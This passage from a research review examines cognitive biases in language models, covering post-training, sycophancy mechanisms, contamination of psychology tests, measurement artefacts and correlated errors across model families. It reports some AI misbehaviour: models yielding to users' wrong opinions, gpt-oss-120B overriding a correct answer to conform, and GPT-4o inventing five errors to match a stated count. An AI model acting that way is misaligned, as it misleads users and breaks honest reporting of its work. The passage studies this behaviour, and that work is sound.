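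The evidence ratio is how much more likely the text's features are in AI writing than in human writing. Suppose they are twice as likely, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds. With a base rate of 20%, the starting log-odds are ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, so the total is −0.69, a probability of 33%. With a base rate of 80%, the starting log-odds are +1.39, so the total is 2.08, a probability of 89%.

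The log-odds rise by 2.77 between the two base rates for any text, because the evidence adds the same number to both totals. Laubrock uses this rise as the reference amount. The table shows what the models' actual shifts would do to the example text if each model started at 33%.

| Judge | Shift in log-odds | Share of the reference amount | Probability of AI with the 80% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
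| Base model with the smallest shift | 0.18 | 6% | 37% |
| Base model with the largest shift | 1.40 | 51% | 67% |
| Ideal judge | 2.77 | 100% | 89% |
| Smallest of the five overshoots | 3.67 | 130% | 95% |
| Largest of the five overshoots | 10.93 | 390% | over 99.99% |

All six base models gave the base rate too little weight by this standard. After post-training, five of the six gave it too much. The exception was OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model, whose shift went from 1.17 to 1.21. Most families therefore changed in the same direction, but the size of the shift varied about threefold among the five that overshot.

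The wording of the base rate affected the size of the shift. When the prompt gave the share of human texts first, the shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 for the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B and from 5.39 to 4.37 for OLMo 2. Both remained well above the reference amount, while OLMo 3 Think remained below it.

A more serious complication is that post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds, and their scores varied more from one text to another. Some of the overshoot may therefore come from a wider scale rather than a greater reliance on the base rate. To check this, Laubrock divided each shift by the typical spread between texts of the same kind. The relative shift still increased in five of the six families. With the alternative wording, which Laubrock tried on only three families, it increased in Gemma 3 4B but not in OLMo 2 or OLMo 3 Think.

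The scores also don't translate directly into answers. In many conditions, a model gave the same answer to nearly every text, whichever base rate appeared in the prompt. The probabilities of "human" and "AI" could change a lot without changing the answer.

### Repeated words and stated opinions

Experiments on the models' internal processing suggest that post-training often adjusts mechanisms that the base model already has. One example is repetition priming, in which seeing a word makes it easier to process the next time. *Automatic or Controlled* (Ren and Wang, 2026) tested it in 15 models from five families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The models classified words such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each word appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words between repetitions, and the earlier words and answers stayed in the prompt.

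Ren and Wang measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers. In all seven base models, this gap grew by between 5.0 and 6.9 from a word's first appearance to its fourth, and the number of words in between made no clear difference. Repetition helped most of the instruction-tuned models much less. In five of the eight, the benefit clearly shrank as more words came between repetitions. In two, Mistral and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, repetition reduced the gap on average.

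People fell between the two groups. Forty participants classified a word in 648 milliseconds at first and in 539 milliseconds by its fourth appearance. Repetition helped them less after longer intervals, as it did most of the tuned models, but it never made them worse. Tuning therefore made most of the models more human-like in how the benefit shrank over longer intervals, but it made some less human-like because repetition worsened their performance.

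Ren and Wang also disabled the ten attention heads that seemed most involved in attending to earlier appearances of a word. The benefit of repetition in base Llama 3 fell from 6.89 to 2.62, but in the tuned version it barely changed, from 2.05 to 1.97. Most of the tuned models still paid extra attention to the earlier word, so post-training seems to have changed how they used the information from it. Ren and Wang could not determine which stage of post-training was responsible.

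Repetition priming isn't a cognitive bias in this experiment, since the earlier answers are useful information. Agreeing with a user's mistake is closer to one. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used science questions that a model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. They ran each question with and without the user's opinion, then copied one attention head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If the model returned towards its original answer, that head had helped carry the opinion's influence.

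Researchers found two groups of attention heads in the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Heads in earlier layers pass on which answer the user prefers, and heads in later layers retrieve an answer whether or not the user has given an opinion. Disabling a few of the earlier heads removed most of the model's agreement with wrong opinions and had little effect on accuracy when the user gave no opinion.

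Chen and colleagues then looked for the same heads in the base model. The two models shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest answer-retrieval heads. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the tuned model's ten main opinion heads, from 0.051 to 0.116, on a scale where 1 means that replacing a head's output fully restores the original answer. The average for the retrieval heads barely changed, from 0.117 to 0.118.

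Llama's post-training more than doubled the influence of the heads that carry a user's opinion and left answer retrieval almost unchanged. This helps explain how post-training can make a tendency much stronger even when it already exists in the base model, as Huang and Cai found for sycophancy in most of the base models they tested. Chen and colleagues found the same two stages in tuned versions of Mistral and Gemma, but they compared base and tuned models only for Llama.

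### Does reasoning training help?

Reasoning training might reduce biases by teaching models to check their first answer. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in simulated price negotiations (*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models*). They told the seller model to use anchoring and measured how much worse the result was for the buyer model. The OpenAI buyers, the reasoning model o1 and the conventional model GPT-4o, both faced GPT-4o as the seller. The Alibaba buyers, the reasoning model QwQ and the conventional model Qwen2.5, both faced Qwen2.5.

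Anchoring affected the reasoning models less. Takenami and colleagues suggest that the models' long written reasoning protected them. The researchers also gave the buyers different personalities, but personality had no significant relationship with how much the anchor affected a buyer.

The experiment can't separate the effect of writing out the reasoning from other effects of the training, because the reasoning models differ from the conventional ones in both. Kraishan held the model fixed by comparing Claude and GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off, and found no reliable reduction in bias. The two results don't directly conflict, because the tasks also differ. A model can reconsider a price several times in a negotiation, but gives only one rating or allocation per question in Kraishan's study.

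Some evidence suggests that the training matters even when a model writes no reasoning. ChatGPT still solved most of the trick questions when it had to answer immediately. OLMo 3 Think did not overshoot the reference amount in Laubrock's test, which used the probabilities of an immediate answer. But Qwen3 8B, which also has a reasoning mode, did overshoot it, so reasoning training doesn't guarantee a moderate response to base rates.

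Reasoning can also support a bias instead of correcting it. In *Sparks of Rationality*, a model told to act afraid worked out what a frightened person would choose.

### Why the results differ

The pattern depends partly on whether a question has a checkable answer. If a developer trains a model on maths puzzles, an automatic check can reward an answer of 59 days and reject 30. It can't do the same for a choice between two phones or for advice about a roommate, so training has to rely on what people wrote or preferred. This fits the split Bini and colleagues found between belief questions and preference questions. On the trick questions, the mistakes that disappeared from ChatGPT all had a correct alternative.

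Tuning can amplify a bias even when the task has a checkable answer. Belief bias rose after tuning in GPT-3, T5 and Mistral, even though logic determines whether an argument is valid. The training data also has to reward the right kind of answer. Common sense usually leads to the right answer on ordinary instructions, so a model tuned mostly on them could learn to rely on whether a conclusion is believable.

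Laubrock provides more direct evidence that the tuning data matters. In a second test, the models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Laubrock measured how well their answers separated true statements from false ones. A score of 0 is chance, 4.54 is the maximum, and a negative score means the model tended to rank false statements above true ones. Base OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and the base version of Apertus, a Swiss model, scored −0.88. After the first stage of post-training, OLMo 2 scored 3.36 and Apertus scored 4.54.

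A simple classifier could perfectly separate true statements from false ones using the base models' internal activations, so these models already contained the information they needed. Post-training taught the models to use it. But post-training made their judgements of AI authorship worse, lowering the same kind of score by an average of 0.34 across the six families.

Laubrock searched OLMo 2's instruction data and found 2,685 conversations with a request to judge whether a statement was true, but none with a request to judge whether a text was AI-generated. A sample of Apertus's data showed the same contrast. This fits the idea that post-training improves the judgements its data covers and can disrupt others. The search looked for particular phrases, so it could have missed some examples.

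To test the effect of the data, Laubrock tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 extra judgements of whether a human or an AI wrote a news article. Correctly labelled judgements raised the score on a separate set of newspaper texts from −0.06 to 2.18 but lowered it on short chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58. The model had learned features that distinguish AI news from human news, and those features were misleading in chats.

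Laubrock also tried labels that followed a stereotype, marking the more formal texts as AI-generated regardless of who wrote them. Compared with random labels, these improved the answers on textbook summaries, where the AI texts were more formal. On newspaper texts, where the AI ones were less formal, scores fell, though not by enough to rule out chance. A small set of examples can therefore lead a model to learn a shortcut that helps on one kind of question and may hurt on another. People who write or rate training examples could unintentionally pass on a biased shortcut in the same way. In the cross-tuning experiment, loss aversion also depended on the instruction dataset.

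The effect of post-training probably also depends on the kind of bias. A good assistant should take account of what the user says, and post-training made models give more weight to a stated base rate and, in Llama, to a stated opinion. It usually reduced the influence of a repeated word, which is less relevant to what the user wants. The slot-machine number in Owusu and Feldman's experiment partly fits this pattern, because low anchors had a less consistent effect after instruction tuning.

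This explanation predicts that tuned models resist irrelevant numbers but defer to relevant ones. The anchoring evidence is too mixed to confirm it, since the tuned Qwen model anchored more strongly than its base version in the multiple-choice slot-machine test. A better test would give the same checkpoints a random number, a reliable estimate and a user's opinion about the same question, and measure which gains influence at each stage of training.

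## How much of the agreement between models is produced by the tests?

The tests produce some of the agreement between models, but nobody has measured how much. Researchers usually give every model the same questions in the same wording and format, so a flaw in a question can shift all the models' answers in the same direction. Other flaws affect only some models and exaggerate the differences between families. Agreement is more convincing when it holds across different tests, as it does for the framing effect in ratings of proposals and in choices between gambles.

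### Models have read about the experiments

Contamination means that a model's training data contains a test, or descriptions of it and its known results. Classic psychology experiments are an extreme case, because textbooks describe both the procedure and what people did. A model that gives the human answer may have the bias, may be repeating the published result, or may recognise the experiment and respond as a participant is supposed to. Since every large developer trains on descriptions of these experiments, any of these three explanations could account for agreement between model families.

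Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these explanations with a set of tests called PsyAgentBench. One test adapts Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people say which of three lines matches a reference line after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. People follow the group in about a third of their answers. In Bose's version, the model reads the wrong answers in a shared transcript before giving its own answer.

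Bose independently varied whether the prompt named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and whether the content was the textbook version or an invented equivalent, such as matching strings of symbols instead of lines. The table shows how often three models followed the group.

| Model | Lines, not named | Lines, named | Symbols, not named | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
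| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |

When the prompt did not name the experiment, all three models almost always gave the right answer. When it did, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B usually followed the group, while the two Llama models still did not. gpt-oss-120B sometimes stated the correct answer before overriding it to conform, so in those cases it had not misjudged the lines. It may have recognised the experiment, or it may have treated the word "conformity" as an instruction. Giving the experiment the wrong name would help distinguish these explanations, but Bose has not tried that yet.

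Familiar content can also make two families look more alike than they are. Bose repeated the test with a sentence telling the model that it was warm and cooperative and valued group harmony. When the prompt also named the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group on 46.2% of the line questions but only 3.8% of the symbol questions. The figures for gpt-oss-120B were 96.7% and 85.8%. A researcher who used only lines would conclude that both models conform under these conditions, but Llama's conformity largely disappeared with the unfamiliar symbols. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama models misread the symbols on up to 10% of questions even without a group.

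Bose ran the other four experiments only on gpt-oss-120B, so they show how much a test can change one model's result but not whether other families would respond the same way. The next table gives the results of three of them, without any added personality.

| Measure | People | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring index | 0.49 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 1.010 |
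| Framing gap | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.787 |
| Sunk-cost effect | 0.35 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

On general-knowledge questions, the anchor had no effect on the model's typical answer. On invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01 across all the personalities tested, so the model nearly copied the anchor. Copying may be sensible there, because the anchor was the only information the model had. In An-Sheng Jhang's experiment, the same model barely anchored when the prompt described the number as random.

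Model families would look alike if they all knew the answer and ignored the anchor, or if they knew nothing about an invented quantity and reasonably used it. People usually know a little about the question. To compare families fairly, researchers could combine Jhang's random and reliable sources with questions that each model knows a little about.

The framing result depended on whether Bose named the experiment. Without the name, gpt-oss-120B chose the safe option almost every time under both wordings. With it, the model chose the safe option 99.4% of the time after gain wording and 37.5% after loss wording, a gap of 61.9 percentage points. The gap was larger for the invented scenario, at 78.7 points, so the model was probably not just repeating percentages from a textbook. It could still have learned that people in framing experiments are expected to change their choice when the wording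 changes. Each version used only one scenario, so the difference between the two gaps may come from the particular stories.

Some models show a framing effect even when the prompt doesn't name the experiment. The six that Chandramouli and Gernand tested showed clear framing gaps without the name, though they might have recognised the outbreak scenario anyway. Removing the name and inventing new content reduces the risk of contamination, but a model may still recognise the structure of a framing experiment in an unfamiliar story.

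The sunk-cost effect stayed within 0.02 of zero in every condition. The prompts included statements that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which nearly gave away the answer. Models from many developers could agree on such a question without having the same tendency to persist. For example, Qwen3-Next persisted much more than the other models in Xiao and Yu's search task, which had no such explicit cue to stop.

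### One wording for every model

A test can also create agreement by using one wording for every model. Bose summarises a 2026 study by Pagliaro that measured this problem with a score called the Bias Strength Index. Pagliaro tested eleven biases in eight models, using control and treatment prompts, and separated the statistical error due to a limited number of answers from the systematic error due to the choice of wording. The systematic error was larger for most of the biases.

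An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a researcher tests one model with five wordings of an anchoring question, 200 times each, and the average scores are +0.30, +0.25, +0.10, +0.05 and −0.10. The overall average is +0.12. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, then 1,000 independent answers give

standard error = 0.5/√1000 ≈ 0.016

The average is more than seven standard errors above zero when each run counts as an observation. If the five wordings are the observations instead, the standard error rises to about 0.072 and the average is only 1.7 standard errors above zero, which could easily happen by chance. Running each prompt another thousand times would shrink the first standard error but barely change the second.

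In Pagliaro's results, too, many of the effects were statistically significant in an analysis of individual trials but not in a stricter test across wordings. The stricter test is more useful because it checks whether the bias would appear if someone else had written the prompt.

The wording of a test can make model families look more or less alike. If a phrase raises every model's bias score by 0.2, models from seven developers will all appear to share a bias. If the phrase affects only some of them, the test will exaggerate the differences. Testing each bias with several wordings, written by different people, would distinguish the two cases.

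*BiAxisBias* (2026), which measures social bias, gives an idea of how much a test can affect the answers. It asked models whether they agreed with each statement, wording the question in five equivalent ways. The answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the combinations of model and statement. Some of that was randomness, since on a smaller set, answers changed 10.5% of the time across three wordings and 6.25% of the time when the same prompt was repeated three times. Larger changes to the task reversed the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of models in the ranking.

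Formatting can affect a model's accuracy even when the words stay the same. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing details such as separators and label styles shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A format that resembles one developer's training data could give that developer's models an advantage unrelated to judgement.

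### Several tests called "framing"

Two studies can report on the same bias while measuring different abilities. Knipper and colleagues ask models to choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. This question has a correct answer, since 11% mortality means 89% survival. Malberg and colleagues compare a model's ratings of the same facts described in two ways, and neither rating is right or wrong on its own.

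The table shows how three invented models respond to both tests. Each model chooses between the two surgeons, then gives the better one a rating out of 7 in separate prompts that state either the survival rate or the death rate.

| Invented model | Chooses the better surgeon | Rating, "89% survive" | Rating, "11% die" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 100% | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Hazel | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Maple | 50% | 5.5 | 4.0 |

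On the choice between surgeons, Cedar and Hazel look identical and Maple looks biased. On the ratings, Cedar and Maple have the same framing effect and Hazel has none. Maple may look biased on the choice because it is bad at subtraction. The choice test misses a real difference between Cedar and Hazel, and it shows a difference between Cedar and Maple that has nothing to do with framing.

Something similar seems to happen with real models. Gemma 2 9B gave the biased answer to 84% of Knipper and colleagues' framing questions, compared with 41% for Llama 3.1 70B. On Malberg and colleagues' test, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.44 and 0.46. Across seven models that appear in both studies, the correlation between the two measures is only about 0.08. This excludes the smallest Llama model, which often failed to choose an answer. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and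 Malberg and colleagues' scores cover a narrow range, but one test clearly can't substitute for the other.

*Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) combines features of both designs. Each of its software-engineering problems has a correct conclusion and comes in two versions, one plain and one with a misleading cue. A model shows bias when it solves the plain version but the cue leads it to an incorrect conclusion. This separates bias from general incompetence better than a single question does. But a model that gets the plain version wrong can't show bias on that problem, so weak models could look resistant. Researchers can check for this by reporting accuracy on the plain versions and comparing models only on problems they all solve without the cue.

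Some tests borrow a human experiment whose logic doesn't work for a language model. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences, a tendency psychologists call the false consensus effect. Bose had a model state a preference and estimate how many others would agree, then compared the estimate with the answers from other runs of the same model. The runs mostly agreed, but the model estimated the modest majorities one might expect among people, so it appeared to underestimate agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 points, the reverse of the human bias.

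Any model that answers consistently could get the same result. A comparison of several developers' models might then report a shared, reversed bias only because it used copies of a model as its population. Comparing the estimates with a survey of people would remove the problem.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* tested how well six models found errors in 123 short passages. The prompt stated how many errors a passage had, and this number was also part of what the models had to report. One prompt overstated the count by exactly two and another understated it by exactly two, so the two prompts always differed by four errors.

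The GPT and Claude models' counts moved by 3.28 to 3.74 errors, or 82% to 94% of that difference, while the two Gemini models' counts moved by only 0.14 and 0.21. This large gap between developers may reflect differences in following instructions rather than in anchoring, because telling a model that a text has "exactly" six errors is close to instructing it to find six. Describing the number as random, or as another reader's guess, would help to separate the two explanations.

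In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt didn't say how many there were. When the prompt said there were six, GPT-4o obeyed by reporting the same error and inventing five more.

The choice of score also changes the ranking within a family. The study's sensitivity index measures how far a supplied number moves a model's count of errors from the count it gives without one. By that measure, GPT-5.4 is much more sensitive to low numbers than GPT-4o. But without a number, GPT-5.4 overcounted by 7.3 errors on average, so a low number could reduce its count much further. Between the high and low prompts, GPT-4o's count changes slightly more than GPT-5.4's (3.74 errors, compared with 3.28). The newer model's apparent increase in sensitivity therefore comes largely from overcounting. The ranking of the two Claude models also reverses when the score changes.

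Telling the models how many errors a passage contained improved their counts much more than their proofreading. On 83 passages, it raised a score based only on the count by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised a score for finding and correcting the errors by 0.04. Models that all repeat the supplied number will look equally accurate on the count, even if they find different errors. Leaving the number out, or scoring each correction, prevents this false agreement.

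### One benchmark in many studies

Agreement between studies is weaker evidence when the studies share questions. Kraishan, the *CogBias* team, and Itzhak and colleagues all used material from Malberg and colleagues' collection.

GPT-4o supplied most of the detail in the collection. It listed eight managerial jobs for each of 25 industries and invented a decision for each job. The researchers reviewed all 200 scenarios, but when they checked the finished tests, they mainly looked at whether GPT-4o had followed the instructions for filling each gap in the templates. A test could pass this check even if it made one option sound more attractive.

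GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and Malberg and colleagues acknowledge that this could have given it an unfair advantage. They expected the effect to be small because the templates left it little freedom. GPT-4o had no obvious advantage, since its mean absolute score was 0.37 and the average for all the models was 0.36. But that comparison would not reveal wording that affects every model equally.

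The dataset has also been public since 2024. Malberg and colleagues asked developers not to train on it, but copies or discussions of it could still end up in newer models' training data. If several developers' models learned the intended answers, they would look more alike and less biased than they are on new problems. Researchers could test for this by having several people and several models write new questions after the tested models had finished training.

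Using another model to check the questions doesn't make them independent. The software-engineering benchmark started with 16 human-written problems, then used AI systems to produce variations and help check them. Human reviewers judged 88% to 99% of the results correct on average. Despite this good rate, an automatic filter may remove the problems that models find hardest to interpret, which would make the tested models look more alike.

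### Option order, answer extraction and refusals

Many models favour an option because of its place in a list. Suppose a model picks the first of two options 30% of the time without regard to content and otherwise chooses each option equally often. If the biased answer always comes first, the model gives it

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65%

of the time. If the biased answer always comes second, the figure is 35%. A shared preference for the first option could therefore make every family look biased, or unbiased, on a test that uses a fixed order.

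Comparing control and treatment prompts removes some of this distortion, as long as both use the same order. But the 30% of answers that depend only on position don't change when the biasing element is added. If the rest shift by 20 points, the measured shift across all answers is 14 points. Two families with the same underlying bias will get different scores if one has a stronger preference for the first option.

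Malberg and colleagues reversed the order in a random half of their tests, which works well with thousands of tests. With only five questions per bias, as in Kraishan's study, random reversal could easily leave the two orders unbalanced. Running every question in both orders is a safer control and also shows how much a model's answer depends on position.

Researchers also have to work out which option a model chose. Knipper and colleagues let models answer freely, then used a program to find phrases resembling each option and check whether nearby words were positive or negative. The option with the highest score counted as the model's choice. Such a program might pick the wrong option if a model wrote "the 83% success rate sounds excellent, but the other surgeon is better." Different developers train their models to write in different styles, so these mistakes could make families look less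 alike than they are.

Malberg and colleagues first let the model reason freely, then used a second prompt to extract its chosen option. This avoids guessing the choice from the tone of nearby words, but the extraction can also fail. Checking a sample of every model's answers by hand would show whether error rates differ between models. Studies should also report the share of unusable answers instead of counting them as unbiased.

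Refusals are a different problem because they may remove the most revealing answers. In Bose's fifth experiment, gpt-oss-120B divided points between members of its own group and another group. When the prompt named the experiment and used the textbook groups, the model refused 23.8% of the time. Adding a sentence that described the model as agreeable or disagreeable reduced refusals to about 2%. Bose's program first recorded the refusals as formatting errors because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes.

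The same underlying tendency can produce quite different scores depending on which runs a model refuses. Suppose that, without refusals, a model would divide the points evenly in 60 of 100 runs and favour its own group by 0.5 in the other 40. Its average favouritism would be 0.20. If it refuses 24 of the runs in which it would show favouritism, the average for the remaining 76 is 0.11. If it refuses 24 of the even runs instead, the average is 0.26.

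Refusals could make model families look similarly fair if developers train their models to refuse the same sensitive questions. If only one developer does so, families with the same underlying tendency could look different. Researchers could show how much refusals affect the comparison by reporting the highest and lowest scores each model could have received if it had answered every question. Less sensitive questions would lead to fewer refusals but might not measure the same bias.

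### A message before the question

Most of these tests use a single prompt, while people usually talk to an assistant over several messages. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested whether a biased message from a user makes the model's next decision more biased. It tested eight models on nine biases from Malberg and colleagues' collection.

Weerasekara and colleagues tested questions alone, after a biased message, and after a neutral message. They included the neutral message because a biased message both adds a bias and turns a single prompt into a conversation, and comparing only the first two conditions would mix these effects. The table shows the average size of the bias scores.

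| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 |

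For Llama-3.1-8B, adding any message raised the score by 0.086, and making the message biased lowered it by 0.035, leaving a net rise of 0.051 between the first column and the last. Without the neutral condition, a researcher would probably attribute that rise to the message's bias. For GPT-4o, the two effects cancelled out, so comparing only those two columns would have shown no difference.

The neutral message raised the score in seven of the eight models, so a study without this control would make them look alike. The exception, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had the fourth-highest score without an earlier message and the lowest after a neutral one. The gap between the highest and lowest scores roughly doubled, from 0.095 to 0.195. Tests with a single prompt may therefore make families look more similar than they are in conversation.

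The biased messages didn't reliably pass on their own biases. For example, a user who showed loss aversion was no more likely to increase a model's loss aversion than a user who showed another bias. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, was the only bias that increased in all eight models. Judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had to recognise the intended bias in every biased message before approving it. The messages may therefore have been unusually obvious, which could have made them easier for the tested models to resist. Claude 3.5 Haiku was both a judge and one of the tested models.

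Weerasekara and colleagues averaged the size of each score and ignored its sign, the same method that made Malberg and colleagues' random dummy look biased. A rise from 0.350 to 0.436 could therefore mean that the model became more biased in the human direction, or only that its answers became more erratic. Signed averages for all three conditions would help distinguish these possibilities, and repeating each prompt would show how much the answers vary by chance.

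## Does agreement across developers point to shared training data?

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, even on questions unrelated to cognitive bias. Shared training text is a plausible reason, but difficult questions, similar post-training and copying between developers could produce much the same pattern. Current evidence shows that some of these causes can't fully explain the pattern, but it doesn't establish shared text as the cause.

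### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It covered 349 open models answering 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard.

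Helm questions have four options, so two models picking wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which puts chance agreement at 12.7%, and the models agreed 42.3% of the time. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who got these questions wrong would probably agree more often than chance too.

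Sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. On Hugging Face, where the models' designs are public, sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 points, and models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than sharing a developer. By Kim and colleagues' fitted values, two models of average accuracy from different developers would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both miss, compared with about 74% if each model were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

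More accurate models might agree more often on the questions they miss because they are converging on the same mistakes, but faulty answer keys could also produce this pattern. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 questions, and two models give the same correct answer to all 30. If both models also miss 270 other questions and give the same wrong answer to half of those, their agreement rate on questions marked wrong is (30 + 135)/300, or 55%. A more accurate pair that misses only 70 others, and again agrees on half, has a rate of (30 + 35)/100, or 65%. The more accurate pair has the higher rate even though both pairs agree equally often on their real mistakes.

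The answer format can also create a pattern. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern across 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small Llama model.

### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of the event in each of 568 yes–no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A model's error on a question is its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

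Some of the events happened before the models' training ended, so their outcomes may have been in the training data. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right and at least 95% confident. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. This check would miss leaked answers that only one model had learned, or that left the models less than 95% confident.

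A more serious problem is that every model's error on a question contains the same outcome, which makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random, averaging 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts have a variance of 0.04, so the errors correlate at

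0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

That is higher than any of the three real correlations. It would be more informative to correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a similar weakness. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the errors of models from different companies typically correlated at about 0.65. Each error is the model's rating minus a human's, so an odd human rating makes all the models look wrong in the same direction.

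All three forecasting models overestimated the probability of events, by an average of 7 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. This is closer to a shared bias, although a cautious forecaster who stayed near 50% would also overestimate if most of the events didn't happen.

Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. The main evidence is that the models' average errors across five topics correlated at 0.87 with those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT came out. On technology questions, for example, both overestimated by about 25 points. But five topics is a very small sample, and the errors of people and models are again measured against the same outcomes. If unusually few of the 16 technology events happened, both would look too optimistic.

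### Thirty models that count as fewer than two

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) studied numerical estimates, which are closer to an anchoring test. It tested 15 open models on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. It measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 10,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of +2. Errors correlated at 0.906 between two answers from the same model and at 0.591 between answers from different models.

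A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of independent answers. If N errors each have variance v, and every pair correlates at r, the variance of their average is

v[1 + (N − 1)r]/N

The average of M independent errors would have a variance of v/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

M = N/[1 + (N − 1)r]

For 30 models with r = 0.591, the effective number is 30/18.14, or about 1.65. Adding more models would barely raise it, because it cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.69 here. The table applies the formula to four sets of answers.

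| Answers combined | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Fermi estimates from one model | 0.906 | 1.10 |
| 30 Fermi estimates from different models | 0.591 | 1.65 |
| Forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.771 | 1.18 |
| Verdicts from nine judge models | 0.391 | 2.18 |

The last row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The comparable number of effective votes for people was 5.79, so people seem to make more varied mistakes. But an answer was scored as correct if it matched what most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct.

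The effective number measures how much averaging helps on a particular set of questions. It doesn't show why the errors correlate, and it can hide how often all the models fail on the same question. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions. In one arrangement, all three miss question 1, and each also misses a different one of the other questions. In another, each pair misses a different one of the first three questions, and all three models get the fourth right. In both, any two models miss exactly one question together, so their errors are uncorrelated. But all three fail together on one question in the first arrangement and on none in the second.

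Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that all 67 models, from 21 developers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is more than twice as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. A few unusually hard or badly marked problems could produce this result, as could a gap in every developer's training data.

### How much the developer matters

If each developer's own data and methods caused most of its models' errors, those errors would correlate much more strongly within model families than between them. The table compares error correlations in three studies. The first two rows come from Chen's tests of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The third row uses each model's average error on each Fermi problem, which is why its figures are above 0.591. The last row comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*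 (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which trained simple classifiers to read 15 open models' verdicts on true and false claims from the models' activations.

| Task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions | 0.528 | 0.459 |
| Harder multiple-choice questions | 0.402 | 0.380 |
| Fermi problems | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| True and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Same-family models are slightly more alike in every row, but the difference on Fermi problems could easily be due to chance (p = .36). On those problems, models from the same generation are more alike than models from different generations (0.871 against 0.824).

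A lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean many fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues calculate the share of false claims that two models both accept as

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

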